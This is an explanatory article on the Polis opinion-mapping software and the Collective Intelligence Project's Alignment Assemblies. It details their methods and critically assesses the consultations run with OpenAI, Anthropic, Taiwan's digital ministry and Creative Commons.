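# Polis, the Alignment Assemblies and Public Consultation on AI Behavior and Policy

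## How Polis works and what an Alignment Assembly is

Polis is an open-source web application for finding out what a large group of people thinks about an issue. Participants respond to a prompt with short statements and vote on statements by others. The software groups participants by their votes and identifies the statements that every group tends to support. Development began in 2012, and governments, journalists, researchers and political movements have used it since. Its best-known use is in Taiwan, where civic technologists began using it in 2015 to help draft national rules on Uber and other subjects.

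In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an American nonprofit, began using Polis and similar tools for public consultations on artificial intelligence (AI), which it called Alignment Assemblies. In AI, "alignment" means getting systems to act in line with human intentions and values. CIP wanted the public to have a say in whose values those would be, and it addressed the results to companies and governments already making decisions about AI.

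### From votes to opinion groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. An organizer writes a prompt and can add seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass, for as many statements as they like. Anyone who finds a view missing can write a new statement for the others to vote on. Researchers use the term wikisurvey for a survey in which participants supply items for one another to judge.

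Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Much of the table stays empty because few people vote on every statement. *Community Voices on AI* (Civic AI Conference, 2026) describes a small exercise at a 2026 conference in Oxford, where 61 people cast 551 votes on 20 statements, filling about 45% of the cells. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It also excludes anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, since a row made up mostly of averages would land in the middle of the map and give the analyst no useful information. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It can exclude many participants. Close to 2,000 people joined the Taiwanese conversation on Uber, and 1,238 remained after moderation and the seven-vote cut.

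Polis then reduces the table to two dimensions by principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which the rows differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a map, near people who voted similarly. Those who voted on few statements still land too close to the center, so the software moves them outward by multiplying their position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the center as before.

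Polis uses a clustering algorithm, k-means, to sort the participants on this map into opinion groups. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that best combines similarity within groups with difference between them. The display changes only after a new number scores best four times in a row. Polis then compares how likely each group's members are to agree or disagree with a statement against the likelihood for everyone else, and lists the statements that set each group apart.

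Polis always returns at least two groups, so two groups in a report are not by themselves evidence that the public is split. The software also forms the groups from a two-dimensional map, which can leave out most of the variation in the votes. In the Uber conversation, the first dimension accounted for 22% of the variance and the second for 6.2%. The first dimension was at least easy to interpret, because it separated supporters of Uber from opponents.

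### Who sees which statement

Polis does not show statements in a purely random order. It draws the next one with a probability that depends on a priority score:

```
priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²
```

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated shares of all voters who agree with the statement or pass on it. E measures how far the statement pulls a person from the center of the map, and so how much a vote on it helps to place that person. N is the number of votes so far. The last factor favors new statements. It equals 9 for a statement with no votes and falls to 2 after fifteen votes. A statement that almost nobody supports is shown less often, which saves people's time but makes the gaps in the table non-random. Small and colleagues concede that this violates the assumptions behind their correction for missing votes. Timing also affects which votes are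 missing, because people who come early never see later statements unless they return.

Moderators also influence the result. Under a strict setting, they approve each statement before anyone votes on it; otherwise, they can remove statements that are abusive or off topic. In the Uber conversation, they cut nearly 200 statements to 98, and some of those removed repeated a sentiment already present. Small and colleagues acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias and that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators" to avoid it.

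### Group-informed consensus

A simple count of agree votes would let the largest group decide what counts as common ground. Polis therefore also computes a score for agreement across groups, group-informed consensus (Small and colleagues write "group-aware"). For each group it estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement, and it multiplies these estimates together:

```
consensus(statement) = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)
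```

"Votes" here means all the votes the group's members cast on the statement, including passes. Suppose one group has 50 voters, another has 10, and everyone votes on two statements. Statement X gets 40 agrees in the large group and 2 in the small one. Statement Y gets 35 in the large group and 7 in the small one. Each has 42 agrees out of 60, or 70%. But X scores 41/52 × 3/12, about 0.20, and Y scores 36/52 × 8/12, about 0.46. X ranks far lower because the small group rejected it, even though that group has only a sixth of the voters.

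The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate, and a group with no votes on a statement counts as one half. Since every factor is below 1, the score falls as the number of groups rises. Agreement of 80% in every group yields roughly 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The score can therefore rank statements within a conversation, but it is of little use for comparing statements from different conversations.

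A platitude can get a high score. One of the statements with the broadest support in the Uber conversation began by declaring safety the top priority. But another called for liability insurance for UberX drivers, which a government can require by law. Support also depended a good deal on wording. Opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi service could improve.

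### Whether voting on statements is deliberation

Political theorists usually define deliberation as people giving reasons for their positions, hearing the reasons against them, and possibly changing their minds. Polis has no reply function, so a voter can reject a statement without explaining why, and its author never learns the reason. A statement can contain a reason, and someone who half agrees with it can submit an amended version, as CIP advised its participants to do. But that version goes to later voters, and the original author may never see it. On this objection, Polis is an opinion poll in which respondents write the questions. Agreement in it shows that people's views already overlapped, but not that anyone kept their view after hearing the arguments against it.

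Polis's makers deliberately left out threads. Small and colleagues argue that threads let individuals drag a conversation off topic, and the Taiwanese facilitators had wanted a way to understand large groups with less moderation than nested discussions require. The makers also intend the tool only to map opinion, with the map "to be fed to subsequent processes". In vTaiwan, the Taiwanese procedure for drafting rules with public participation, face-to-face dialogue followed the online vote. *‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems* (2023) likewise treats such systems as a complement to deeper deliberation, or a fallback where that is impossible.

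This is a good answer for vTaiwan, where people did meet and argue, but a weak one for any consultation that ends when the voting does. Polis's makers obscure this difference by presenting it as a way of "scaling deliberation". *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls it a platform for "collective self-representation", a more modest description that fits the mechanism better.

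Some of the disagreement is over what "deliberation" means. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include a member of CIP, starts from Thomas Hobbes's definition of deliberation as what goes on in one person before that person acts. Somebody who thinks hard before pressing "disagree" has deliberated in this sense, but that doesn't address the critics' point that participants never had to answer one another.

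### The Collective Intelligence Project

Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) in early 2023 with the motto "pilots over papers". Siddarth had worked in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Huang had been a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. Later accounts name Siddarth and Huang as the founders. CIP's launch white paper described a "transformative technology trilemma": people who think about powerful technologies tend to assume that they must sacrifice technological progress, public participation or safety. According to the paper, markets left to themselves sacrifice safety, rule by a few trusted institutions sacrifices participation, and a general turn against technology sacrifices progress. CIP proposed to look for institutions that could serve all three goals. The first project on its list for eliciting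 public values was a citizens' assembly on the deployment of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

CIP is a charity and says it currently accepts only philanthropic donations. The Ford Foundation approved $100,000 for it in June 2023, paid through the RadicalXChange Foundation. That December, CIP was among the recipients of a $30 million philanthropic program for more inclusive AI, which funded it to host a series of Alignment Assemblies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). However, people did move between CIP and the companies it dealt with. By 2025, Huang was a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*

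### The case for Alignment Assemblies

CIP argued for the assemblies in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, published before its first pilot with a company. It thought the usual division of labor, in which technologists build, investors steer and regulators step in after harm, was too slow for a technology that spreads as fast as AI, and that society was still arguing over the basics of social media. It also argued that a small number of bodies held the power to decide: AI labs, their suppliers of hardware and computing, their investors, and policymakers. CIP planned to bring public input directly to labs and policymakers, and to work in months instead of years. It expected the first attempts to be "imperfect and flawed".

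Huang described the procedure in an interview, C/Change's *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*. CIP starts with a decision it wants to influence, asks whether public input would improve it, and only then decides whom to ask, what to ask and which tool to use. A roundtable of engineers, researchers and members of the public can follow the survey. Huang thought citizens' assemblies, in which a group chosen by lot meets over several sessions and hears from experts, were too slow and expensive for the many smaller decisions a company like OpenAI makes.

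The speed of the early assemblies had drawbacks. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* judged that they fell short of the standards for citizens' assemblies because they ran only online, centered on the United States and left their final effect unclear. Siddarth defended the approach by saying that CIP could have spent ten years designing a perfect process but preferred to show that such assemblies were possible.

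To tie a consultation to a decision, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) looked for what it called a committed audience. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* says that OpenAI, in that role, promised to take part in a roundtable and to consider the results and respond to them. OpenAI did not promise to carry out what the public asked for. In the interview, Huang had described a more ambitious aim, which was to get the decision-maker "to commit to implementing public input". A duty to respond still has some force, since a company that has promised a public answer cannot quietly shelve the report. Democracy Technologies reported that CIP took no money from the AI developers it partnered with and kept editorial control of the consultations.

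The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five pilots in its 2023 roadmap, not all of which used Polis. The OpenAI pilot used AllOurIdeas, where people see two statements at a time and choose the one they prefer, which makes it better suited to ranking than Polis.

| Partner or occasion | Question | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Summit for Democracy | What do policymakers think about generative AI's impact on democracy? | Polis |
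| OpenAI | Which risks of language models does the US public want to measure and reduce? | AllOurIdeas |
| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | How should Taiwan's policy respond to generative AI? | Polis and face-to-face workshops |
| Anthropic | What principles does the public want AI to follow? | Polis |
| Creative Commons, the open-licensing organization | How should it respond to AI training on works under its licenses? | None named in CIP's list |

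The pilot with Anthropic became known as Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, screened for some prior knowledge of AI, proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental version of Claude on the 75 resulting principles but did not release it to the public.

### The first pilot, at the Summit for Democracy

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran its first assembly with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, at the end of March 2023. It was held to coincide with the second Summit for Democracy, an international meeting initiated by the White House. CIP's invitation, *Share your views on Generative AI*, asked among other things how generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) might affect "what we think of as knowledge or truth", and how it could improve democracy. Participants voted anonymously. CIP warned that the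 result "is not intended to be, and cannot be, fully representative".

Tang later described the outcome in *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, a talk published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Opinion at the time, above all on Twitter, was sharply divided between people who wanted faster AI development and people who feared it. Participants in the Polis exercise nevertheless agreed more than they disagreed, and all sides recognized deepfakes and election disinformation as short-term risks. Tang explained on another occasion that this concern could unite "a doomer or a boomer" because a society that loses the ability to coordinate cannot deal with its other problems either.

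The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Neither Tang nor CIP gives a number of participants in these accounts, and the participants were people around a summit on democracy, who were likely to worry about elections. How much consensus appears also depends on which statements people submit and on a routing rule that favors statements with support. CIP had told participants that it would feed their views "into concrete decisions of AI labs and policymakers", but it did not name a decision. Tang and CIP passed the findings to leading labs and encouraged them to hold more detailed discussions. Before the first vote in the next pilot, in June, OpenAI had promised CIP that it would respond.

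## Two consultations addressed to OpenAI in 2023

In the June pilot, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked which risks of large language models the American public most wanted companies to measure and reduce. It framed the exercise around evaluations, which test what a model does or how its use affects people. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that an evaluation is specific enough for a company to build, and that evaluations are cumulative, so a company can test for both manipulation and bias without settling which matters more. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said in a talk that July, OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), that she had at first doubted this was the right question. She changed her mind because AI companies already rely on evaluations to understand their models.

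### What a priority score means

CIP ran this pilot on AllOurIdeas, a pairwise wikisurvey that lets participants vote on as many pairs as they like and skip a pair by choosing "I can't decide". A Polis user can agree with two statements or reject both, but a vote on AllOurIdeas always ranks one above the other. Salganik and Levy (2015), in *Wiki Surveys*, defend this design by arguing that policymakers with limited resources need priorities. They add that the design makes manipulation harder. The site chooses the pairs, so someone who wants to push one idea may have to vote many times before it comes up.

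Their method estimates how much each respondent *j* values each item *i*, written θ(j,i), and uses other people's votes to fill in comparisons that the respondent never made. It then turns the estimates into a score:

```
score(i) = 100 × average of Φ(θ(j,i) − θ(j,k))
           over all respondents j and all other items k
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference in value into a probability. If a respondent values two items equally, Φ gives 0.5; if one is ahead by 1, it gives about 0.84. A score of 67 means an estimated 67% chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer the item to another item chosen at random. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the scores of all items average 50.

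CIP called this number the "Priority Score". The scores make sense as the percentage of comparisons a statement won, so a statement that wins two comparisons for every one it loses scores 67. CIP described the score as a ratio of wins to losses, but that can't be literally right, because the lowest score was 20 and the least popular statement would have won twenty times for every loss.

Pairwise votes reveal only relative preferences, as Salganik and Levy point out, so a score of 67 also does not mean that 67% of participants agreed with the statement. Even if participants had approved of every statement in the pool, about half of the scores would still have been below 50.

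### The ranking

CIP recruited a sample of 1,000 Americans that matched census figures for age, gender, income and region. It told them the results would inform decisions at leading AI labs. Participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to "make sure" of in "making AI safe for the public". After moderation, there were 136 statements, 92 written by CIP as seeds and 44 contributed by participants.

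Participants wrote all five of the highest-scoring statements. The top statement, at 67, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and that overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The second, at 66, was a call for sufficient regulation. The other three, at 63 or 64, were calls for fact-checking and controls on hate speech and violence, for AI that helps people and does not hurt them, and for safeguards against subversive uses.

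If the top five places had been filled at random, participants' statements would have taken all five about once in 330 tries. Salganik and Levy saw a similar pattern in two earlier surveys. Respondents wrote eight of the ten best-scoring ideas in a New York City survey on sustainability and seven of ten in an OECD survey on education. Salganik and Levy attribute this to respondents adding far more ideas than the organizers and to the scores of those ideas varying more, so that the highest and lowest scores tended to be theirs. The number of ideas can't explain CIP's result, because participants supplied only a third of the pool. Greater variance may explain it, and so may wording. The winning statement combines two concerns and the third-placed one combines several, which gives a voter more than one reason to choose them.

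CIP also sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. The top three categories, oversight, understanding and governance, all concern how to deal with risks. Misuse, in fourth place, was the highest-ranking category about a specific risk. CIP concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk.

### How far the findings hold

The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also statements that CIP could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. A statement calling for dropping regulations and letting AI "run wild" stayed in the pool and finished last with a score of 20. CIP reported that people "categorically reject" a Wild West. Participants did clearly prefer almost any other statement, but this one still won about one comparison in five, and it hardly fits a sentence about making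 AI safe. Because nobody could vote on stopping AI development, the ranking doesn't show how popular that position was.

A statement that AI models are dangerous and need regulating like nuclear weapons also did badly, scoring 35, the third-lowest result. Participants rated general support for regulation above both extremes that remained in the pool.

The finding that governance outranks specific risks is weaker. A participant can reasonably prefer "sufficient regulations" to a statement about misinformation without caring less about misinformation, because regulation could cover it along with everything else. The averages also depend on which statements CIP put in each category. Each statement counts equally, so a few dull seed statements about a risk would lower that risk's average. The category sizes in CIP's appendix add up to 166, thirty more than the number of statements, so CIP presumably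 counted some statements more than once.

Little in the vote showed concern about overreliance apart from the top-ranked statement, which is at least as much about understanding AI as about depending on it. The category nearest to overreliance, AI's impact on abilities such as critical thinking, contained three statements and came twelfth of fifteen. Most of the detail came from the roundtable with OpenAI, where six participants spoke. CIP had chosen them from the first people to volunteer, after short conversations to check that they were serious. One, who used ChatGPT every day, compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorizing routes, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". This testimony is useful for understanding how overreliance might develop, but it doesn't show how many Americans worry about it.

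### What OpenAI promised

CIP set out to produce a list of risks for evaluation but found that people were mainly concerned about other things, so only one of its six recommendations is about evaluations. OpenAI's reply, which CIP published in the same report, is two paragraphs long.

| CIP's recommendation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Monitor effects after release | Declared itself dedicated to understanding these effects and sharing insights about them |
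| Create evaluations for overreliance | Agreed on the need for more thorough evaluation; pointed to its existing discussion of the risk |
| Show that usage policies are being enforced | No specific answer |
| Share data on how people use the models | No commitment on usage data; a general statement about sharing insights with industry and governments |
| Invest in public understanding of AI | Pointed to early efforts in recent blog posts |
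| Create forums for public input | Pointed to its grant program and its network of outside testers |

OpenAI kept its promise to be a committed audience by attending the roundtable and responding publicly, and it also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. But it announced no new test, dataset or deadline, and committed instead to research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations". Its grant program had begun before the June vote, so the vote can't have caused it. The most striking gap is that OpenAI did not address enforcement, even though CIP had given concrete examples. Judges in several countries had used ChatGPT in writing decisions, although OpenAI's policy barred its use for high-risk government decisions.

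Ahmad had explained part of this caution in the July talk. She said OpenAI wanted to move slowly because feeding public input straight into training could have unintended consequences for very many users. She also conceded that such a process could lose some legitimacy if OpenAI acted slowly.

### The grants and the vTaiwan method

OpenAI had opened its own program for public input on May 25, 2023. Its announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 from the company's nonprofit parent for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by October 20. OpenAI supplied questions about model behavior, such as when an assistant may give medical advice, and teams could add their own. The results would not bind OpenAI for the time being, and the company wrote that progress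 on the process mattered more than the answers.

Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One went to Recursive Public, a project by the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese community vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization based in the United States and Britain.

vTaiwan grew out of g0v, a network of Taiwanese civic programmers, after the Sunflower Movement, the 2014 student occupation of Taiwan's parliament. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, an article by the vTaiwan contributor Peter Jia-Wei Cui, describes its method in four stages. In the proposal stage the community defines an issue and identifies the people with a stake in it. It then collects opinions openly, often through Polis, and picks out the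 points of widest agreement and sharpest dispute. In the deliberation stage stakeholders discuss the disputed points. The community finally turns whatever they agree on into a report or draft regulations. The method contributed to more than 20 reviews of legislation, but activity stopped after 2019 as members left, the government turned to other channels and the pandemic began. Volunteers relaunched vTaiwan in 2023.

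For AI, the team wanted an open-ended process, because both the technology and people's priorities keep changing. In *Recursive Public*, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) use "recursion" to mean feeding the results of one consultation into the next. They acknowledge that the pilot was too short to really test this.

### Broad agreement and narrow disagreement

The pilot used Polis with three cohorts. The international cohort proposed priorities for AI. The youth and Taiwanese cohorts considered a question from OpenAI's list about what principles should guide AI on topics that involve both human rights and local law or culture, such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights, and whether its answers should depend on where people use it. Devine and colleagues counted 70% agreement with a statement as firm consensus.

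| Cohort | Question | Statements | 70% agreement or more | 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International (528 people) | Priorities for AI | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Youth (327) | Local law and culture | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |
| Taiwan (212) | Local law and culture | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |

The youth cohort split most evenly on whether AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions in their answers, with 144 agreeing and 106 disagreeing. In the same cohort, 74 agreed that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights, and 195 disagreed.

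Devine and colleagues infer that the public largely agrees on broad questions about governing AI, but that this consensus "may break down" on narrower decisions. This is plausible, since people can agree that AI should be transparent and still disagree about what a company must disclose. But the counts are poor evidence for it, because different people answered the two questions. The youth and Taiwanese cohorts answered the same question, yet their figures (4% and 57%) are further apart than those of the Taiwanese and international cohorts. Something other than the breadth of the question must therefore account for much of the variation.

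The youth cohort's low count of consensus statements, two out of 51, may partly reflect how the team counted. If only "agree" votes count towards consensus, a statement that nearly everyone rejects is treated as a failure to agree. For example, 55 people supported and 207 opposed a statement that ChatGPT should answer differently on women's rights depending on the country. Devine and colleagues list it as divisive, although 79% of those who took a side opposed it. The youth cohort was closer to a common position than the count suggests.

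The choice of question also mattered. Under the team's design, only contentious subjects move on to a narrower "deep dive", so that stage starts with a harder subject. People asked for priorities can name good things without giving up one to get another, but when asked about rights and culture they have to choose between two values. A fairer test would ask the same people about both a general principle and a specific application of it.

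The best support for the inference comes from a meeting of about 40 people in Taiwan, held after the online vote there. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an output is biased, but they argued over who should. Most also wanted new rules on data and privacy, but disagreed about where to set the limits. In both cases the same group agreed on a principle and disagreed about how to apply it, although the evidence is a short summary by the project's own analysts.

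The way participants were recruited limits what the results can show about the public. The team relied on social media, newsletters and professional contacts, and found young participants through a Chatham House network. In the international cohort, 52% of participants came from Britain, 52% worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men. Devine and colleagues defend this as vTaiwan's "voices in the room" approach, which tries to include everyone with a stake in an issue rather than a cross-section of the population. That approach makes sense for a dispute over taxis, where the stakeholders are easy to list, but is harder to apply to AI, which affects nearly everyone. OpenAI's review of the grants gives further reason for caution. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. Many also found that opinions could change from day to day, and the youth vote lasted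 two days.

The report's own figures also vary. It lists 51 statements for the youth cohort in one place and 59 in another. The three cohorts total 1,067 people, which fits the claim of more than 1,000 participants, but a later passage lists "700+" participants in the digital consultations.

### Grouping ideas with Talk to the City

On the broad question, people agreed so widely that Polis could not separate them into very distinct groups. The team therefore added Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute. Polis groups people by their votes, whereas Talk to the City uses the text of statements to group those with similar meanings. A language model extracts the main arguments, and the software converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that arguments with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Clustering algorithms then group arguments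 whose embeddings are close together, and a language model drafts a label and a summary for each group.

The method suits an open question because a map of voters can hide ideas shared by people who disagree about much else. It produced nine clusters, including digital rights, geopolitics, and AI and power. Three concerned the environment, but this does not necessarily mean that a third of the participants cared most about it, because the size and number of clusters depend on what people wrote, not on how many supported it. Analysts had to rename clusters by hand because the tool had proposed nearly identical labels for two of the environmental ones.

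Devine and colleagues used the map to separate areas of agreement, such as digital rights, from "notably more divisive" ones, such as geopolitics. But the map included only statements with more than five votes on which more than 75% of voters gave the same answer. This filter cut the statements from 389 to 250 and removed the most contested ones, so the areas described as divisive are those where the majorities were smaller, though still above 75%.

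The team also had Anthropic's model Claude summarize the youth vote and found that its summary matched the human one well. But the vote totals in Claude's summary are inconsistent. Its three themes have 203 "disagree" votes combined, while the statement on women's rights alone had 207. Those totals therefore can't support the summary's conclusion that universal principles had the most consensus. Devine and colleagues nevertheless judged that language models could already write summaries as good as the analysts' or better, and expected a lack of trust to slow their adoption.

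### No decision at the end

In their grant application, vTaiwan and Chatham House had warned that people might have less reason to take part without a government-mandated outcome. More than enough people came, but according to Cui's article for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, participants in Taiwan wondered whether OpenAI's developers would take them seriously, even as they saw a rare chance to influence such a company. The team sent its results to OpenAI and recommended a follow-up that would bring several communities together around one concrete company decision and give them some limited power over it. Devine and colleagues call the lack of a firm decision at the end a significant departure from vTaiwan's usual practice, in which Taiwan's parliament had made that decision.

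## Polis consultations in Taiwan, the open-licensing movement and the United States

Taiwan's government was better placed than vTaiwan and Chatham House to follow a consultation with a decision, because a ministry could do both. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) announced on May 25 that it had joined CIP's program and hoped to supply useful information to policymakers. The cabinet was then drafting a basic law on AI. Audrey Tang, the minister who would receive the results, had also helped CIP set up the program.

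### Taiwan's 2023 vote on generative AI

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs tied its first assembly to the Ideathon, a public call for proposals for a diverse and inclusive society in 2040 (*2023 IDEATHON*, 2023). Alongside it, the ministry used its own Polis site to ask people what they thought of generative AI. By August 1, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, or about 21 per person, according to the ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. Polis placed only 260 of the voters in its three opinion groups. Analysts at National Chengchi University described one group as attached to human contact, one as neutral and one as optimistic about AI tools.

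Voters agreed most widely that AI-generated content should name its sources (95%), that public servants need training before they use AI at work (92%) and that rules on AI should take account of different cultures (88%). One statement on the list of views common to all groups reached 100% agreement, but only 27 people voted on it, while most of the others on that list had more than 150 votes.

Participants were most evenly split over whether people can trust the government to use AI in its work. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' English report gives 36% agreement and 5% disagreement. The ministry's Chinese draft, *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, gives 35% disagreement, which better fits the statement's place at the top of the list of divisive statements. In Chinese, 60% also agreed that things humans create are more meaningful than things AI creates, but the English report swaps humans and AI.

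Tang said that after the Ideathon "we discovered" that Taiwanese people expected the public sector to lead in using generative AI. The Polis vote only partly supports this. Some 87% agreed that AI could lighten civil servants' work if the government found a way to protect confidential information. But of the 48 people who voted on whether they trusted the government to use AI, barely a third said they did.

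Workshops in Taipei and Tainan followed on August 26 and September 2, with 95 participants in all. Most had entered the Ideathon and volunteered to come, and more than 60% worked in digital technology or design. They watched a short play about AI in an office and a school, then sat at tables organized by topic. The university had drawn the six topics partly from the Polis vote. Participants discussed AI's effects and then policy tools.

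One practical question still open for the ministry was how the next Ideathon should treat entries made with AI. Participants at most tables in Taipei saw no need for a separate category as long as entrants disclosed their use of AI, but participants at the Tainan session wanted separate categories.

The university team wrote that such participation could serve as a "legitimate foundation" for national governance. Its judgment was sounder elsewhere in the report, where it acknowledged that the participants were a particular group and that nobody could guarantee an effect on policy.

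Tang claimed one concrete effect, on TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. In April 2024, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang told the companies that the 2023 assembly had helped to write TAIDE's "constitutional documents", which are written principles for training a model. Tang gave no example of a principle, and most of the workshops' recommendations concern labor, industry and regulation, with little about how a chatbot should answer. The claim may be right, but the published results don't show which principles the public supplied.

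The workshops had little chance of influencing the cabinet's guidelines on generative AI in government. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* already described the guidelines as "recently published", and workshop exhibits demonstrated systems that complied with them.

### The assembly of March 2024

The ministry's next assembly used deliberative polling instead of Polis. In this method, participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it, question experts and then answer the survey again. The subject was information integrity, meaning whether people can rely on what they find online. On March 23, 2024, 447 citizens met in small groups on Stanford University's online platform, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

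Recruitment was also far more careful than in 2023. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes how the government sent 200,000 text messages at random, received 1,760 valid responses and selected people by age, gender and place of residence. But fewer than 1% of those invited responded, and the resulting group was unusually educated, with about 88% holding at least a college degree. The organizers had wanted roughly half to need a computer or the internet for work, but 93% did.

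In the second survey, support for requiring large platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content and data fell unexpectedly, from 83% before the discussion to 56% after it. Other measures lost only a little support. After the discussion, 90% still wanted users to label AI-generated material, and 86% still wanted substantial fines for platforms whose misuse of AI damages information integrity. Participants told the organizers that the subject was more complex than they had thought.

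A Polis vote would have recorded only the 83%, and most readers would have called it a consensus. This is the best evidence from any of these consultations for the objection that Polis measures opinions nobody has yet challenged. Support for other Polis results might not shrink in the same way, since most of the proposals in Taiwan survived the discussion.

Some answers were still hard to use after deliberation. By then, 85% agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both. Respondents scored each proposal separately, so they did not have to choose between the two as they would have in a pairwise vote.

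Tang took the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on April 17, with requests to mark generative AI clearly and cite its sources, suspend accounts that persistently post deceptive content, and put watermarks or signatures on AI-generated media. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that all four companies agreed that AI should be trustworthy, accurate and secure, and that Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement to let the ministry's evaluation center test their language models. On labels, the companies mostly described work already under way. Google's representative cited a YouTube disclosure rule the company had announced in December, three months before the assembly.

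### What reached Taiwanese law

The closest match between an assembly and a law is in the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, in force since July 31, 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. It requires disclosure when online advertisements show a person's likeness made with deepfake technology or AI, as Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains. The ministry fairly described this duty as "in line with public expectations", though the cabinet had its own reasons to act against fraud. The duty is also much narrower than the labeling of AI-generated content across large platforms that the assembly supported. The government fined Meta NT$500,000 for each of two offenses under the act, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Those fines were for failing to disclose who had made and paid for advertisements, not for missing AI labels.

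The connection to the AI Basic Act is weaker. Taiwan enacted it on December 23, 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and promulgated it in January 2026. It sets out seven principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, and makes the digital ministry responsible for developing a framework for classifying AI risks. The Taipei Times reported that government agencies had to assess the risks of their own AI use by July 2026. The cabinet had begun drafting the act before the ministry's first Polis vote, and its principles are general enough to fit the results of almost any consultation. vTaiwan was another channel for public views, since Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, listed the bill among its topics for 2024. The assemblies may have informed the officials who worked on the act, but the ministry's accounts don't connect any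 particular provision to them.

### Twenty-five voters at the Creative Commons summit

At its Global Summit in Mexico City in October 2023, Creative Commons asked participants how it should respond to AI training on works under its licenses. Creative Commons' *What does the CC Community Think about Regulating Generative AI?* reports that 25 people cast 604 votes on about 33 statements. Everyone rejected the idea that the organization should stay out of AI policy.

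Polis found three opinion groups, which the organizers named. The percentages look more solid than the numbers of people behind them.

| Group | Share | People | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moat Protectors | 16% | 4 | Keep to existing expertise; allow noncommercial training in the public interest |
| AI Oversight Maximalists | 36% | 9 | Take every available action, including political lobbying |
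| Equitable Benefit Seekers | 32% | 8 | Protect traditional knowledge and share the profits from AI |

The remaining four people belong to no group. The Moat Protectors group has only four members, so one person's absence would have reduced it by a quarter.

Small groups also have a disproportionate effect on group-informed consensus, which multiplies the estimated agreement in each group. With groups of four, nine and eight, and everyone voting, a unanimous statement scores 0.68. One dissenter among the nine lowers the score to 0.61, and one among the four lowers it to 0.55. A single Moat Protector therefore has about twice as much effect on the score as a single Oversight Maximalist. This protects minorities when a group represents many people, but in a group of four it mostly amplifies one person's opinion.

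Creative Commons acknowledged these limits, comparing the turnout with the more than 22,000 members of its online chat community and noting that Americans and Europeans were probably overrepresented. The vote was a reasonable way to start a discussion among the people in the room, but 21 people are too few to establish that the worldwide movement has the three factions the names suggest.

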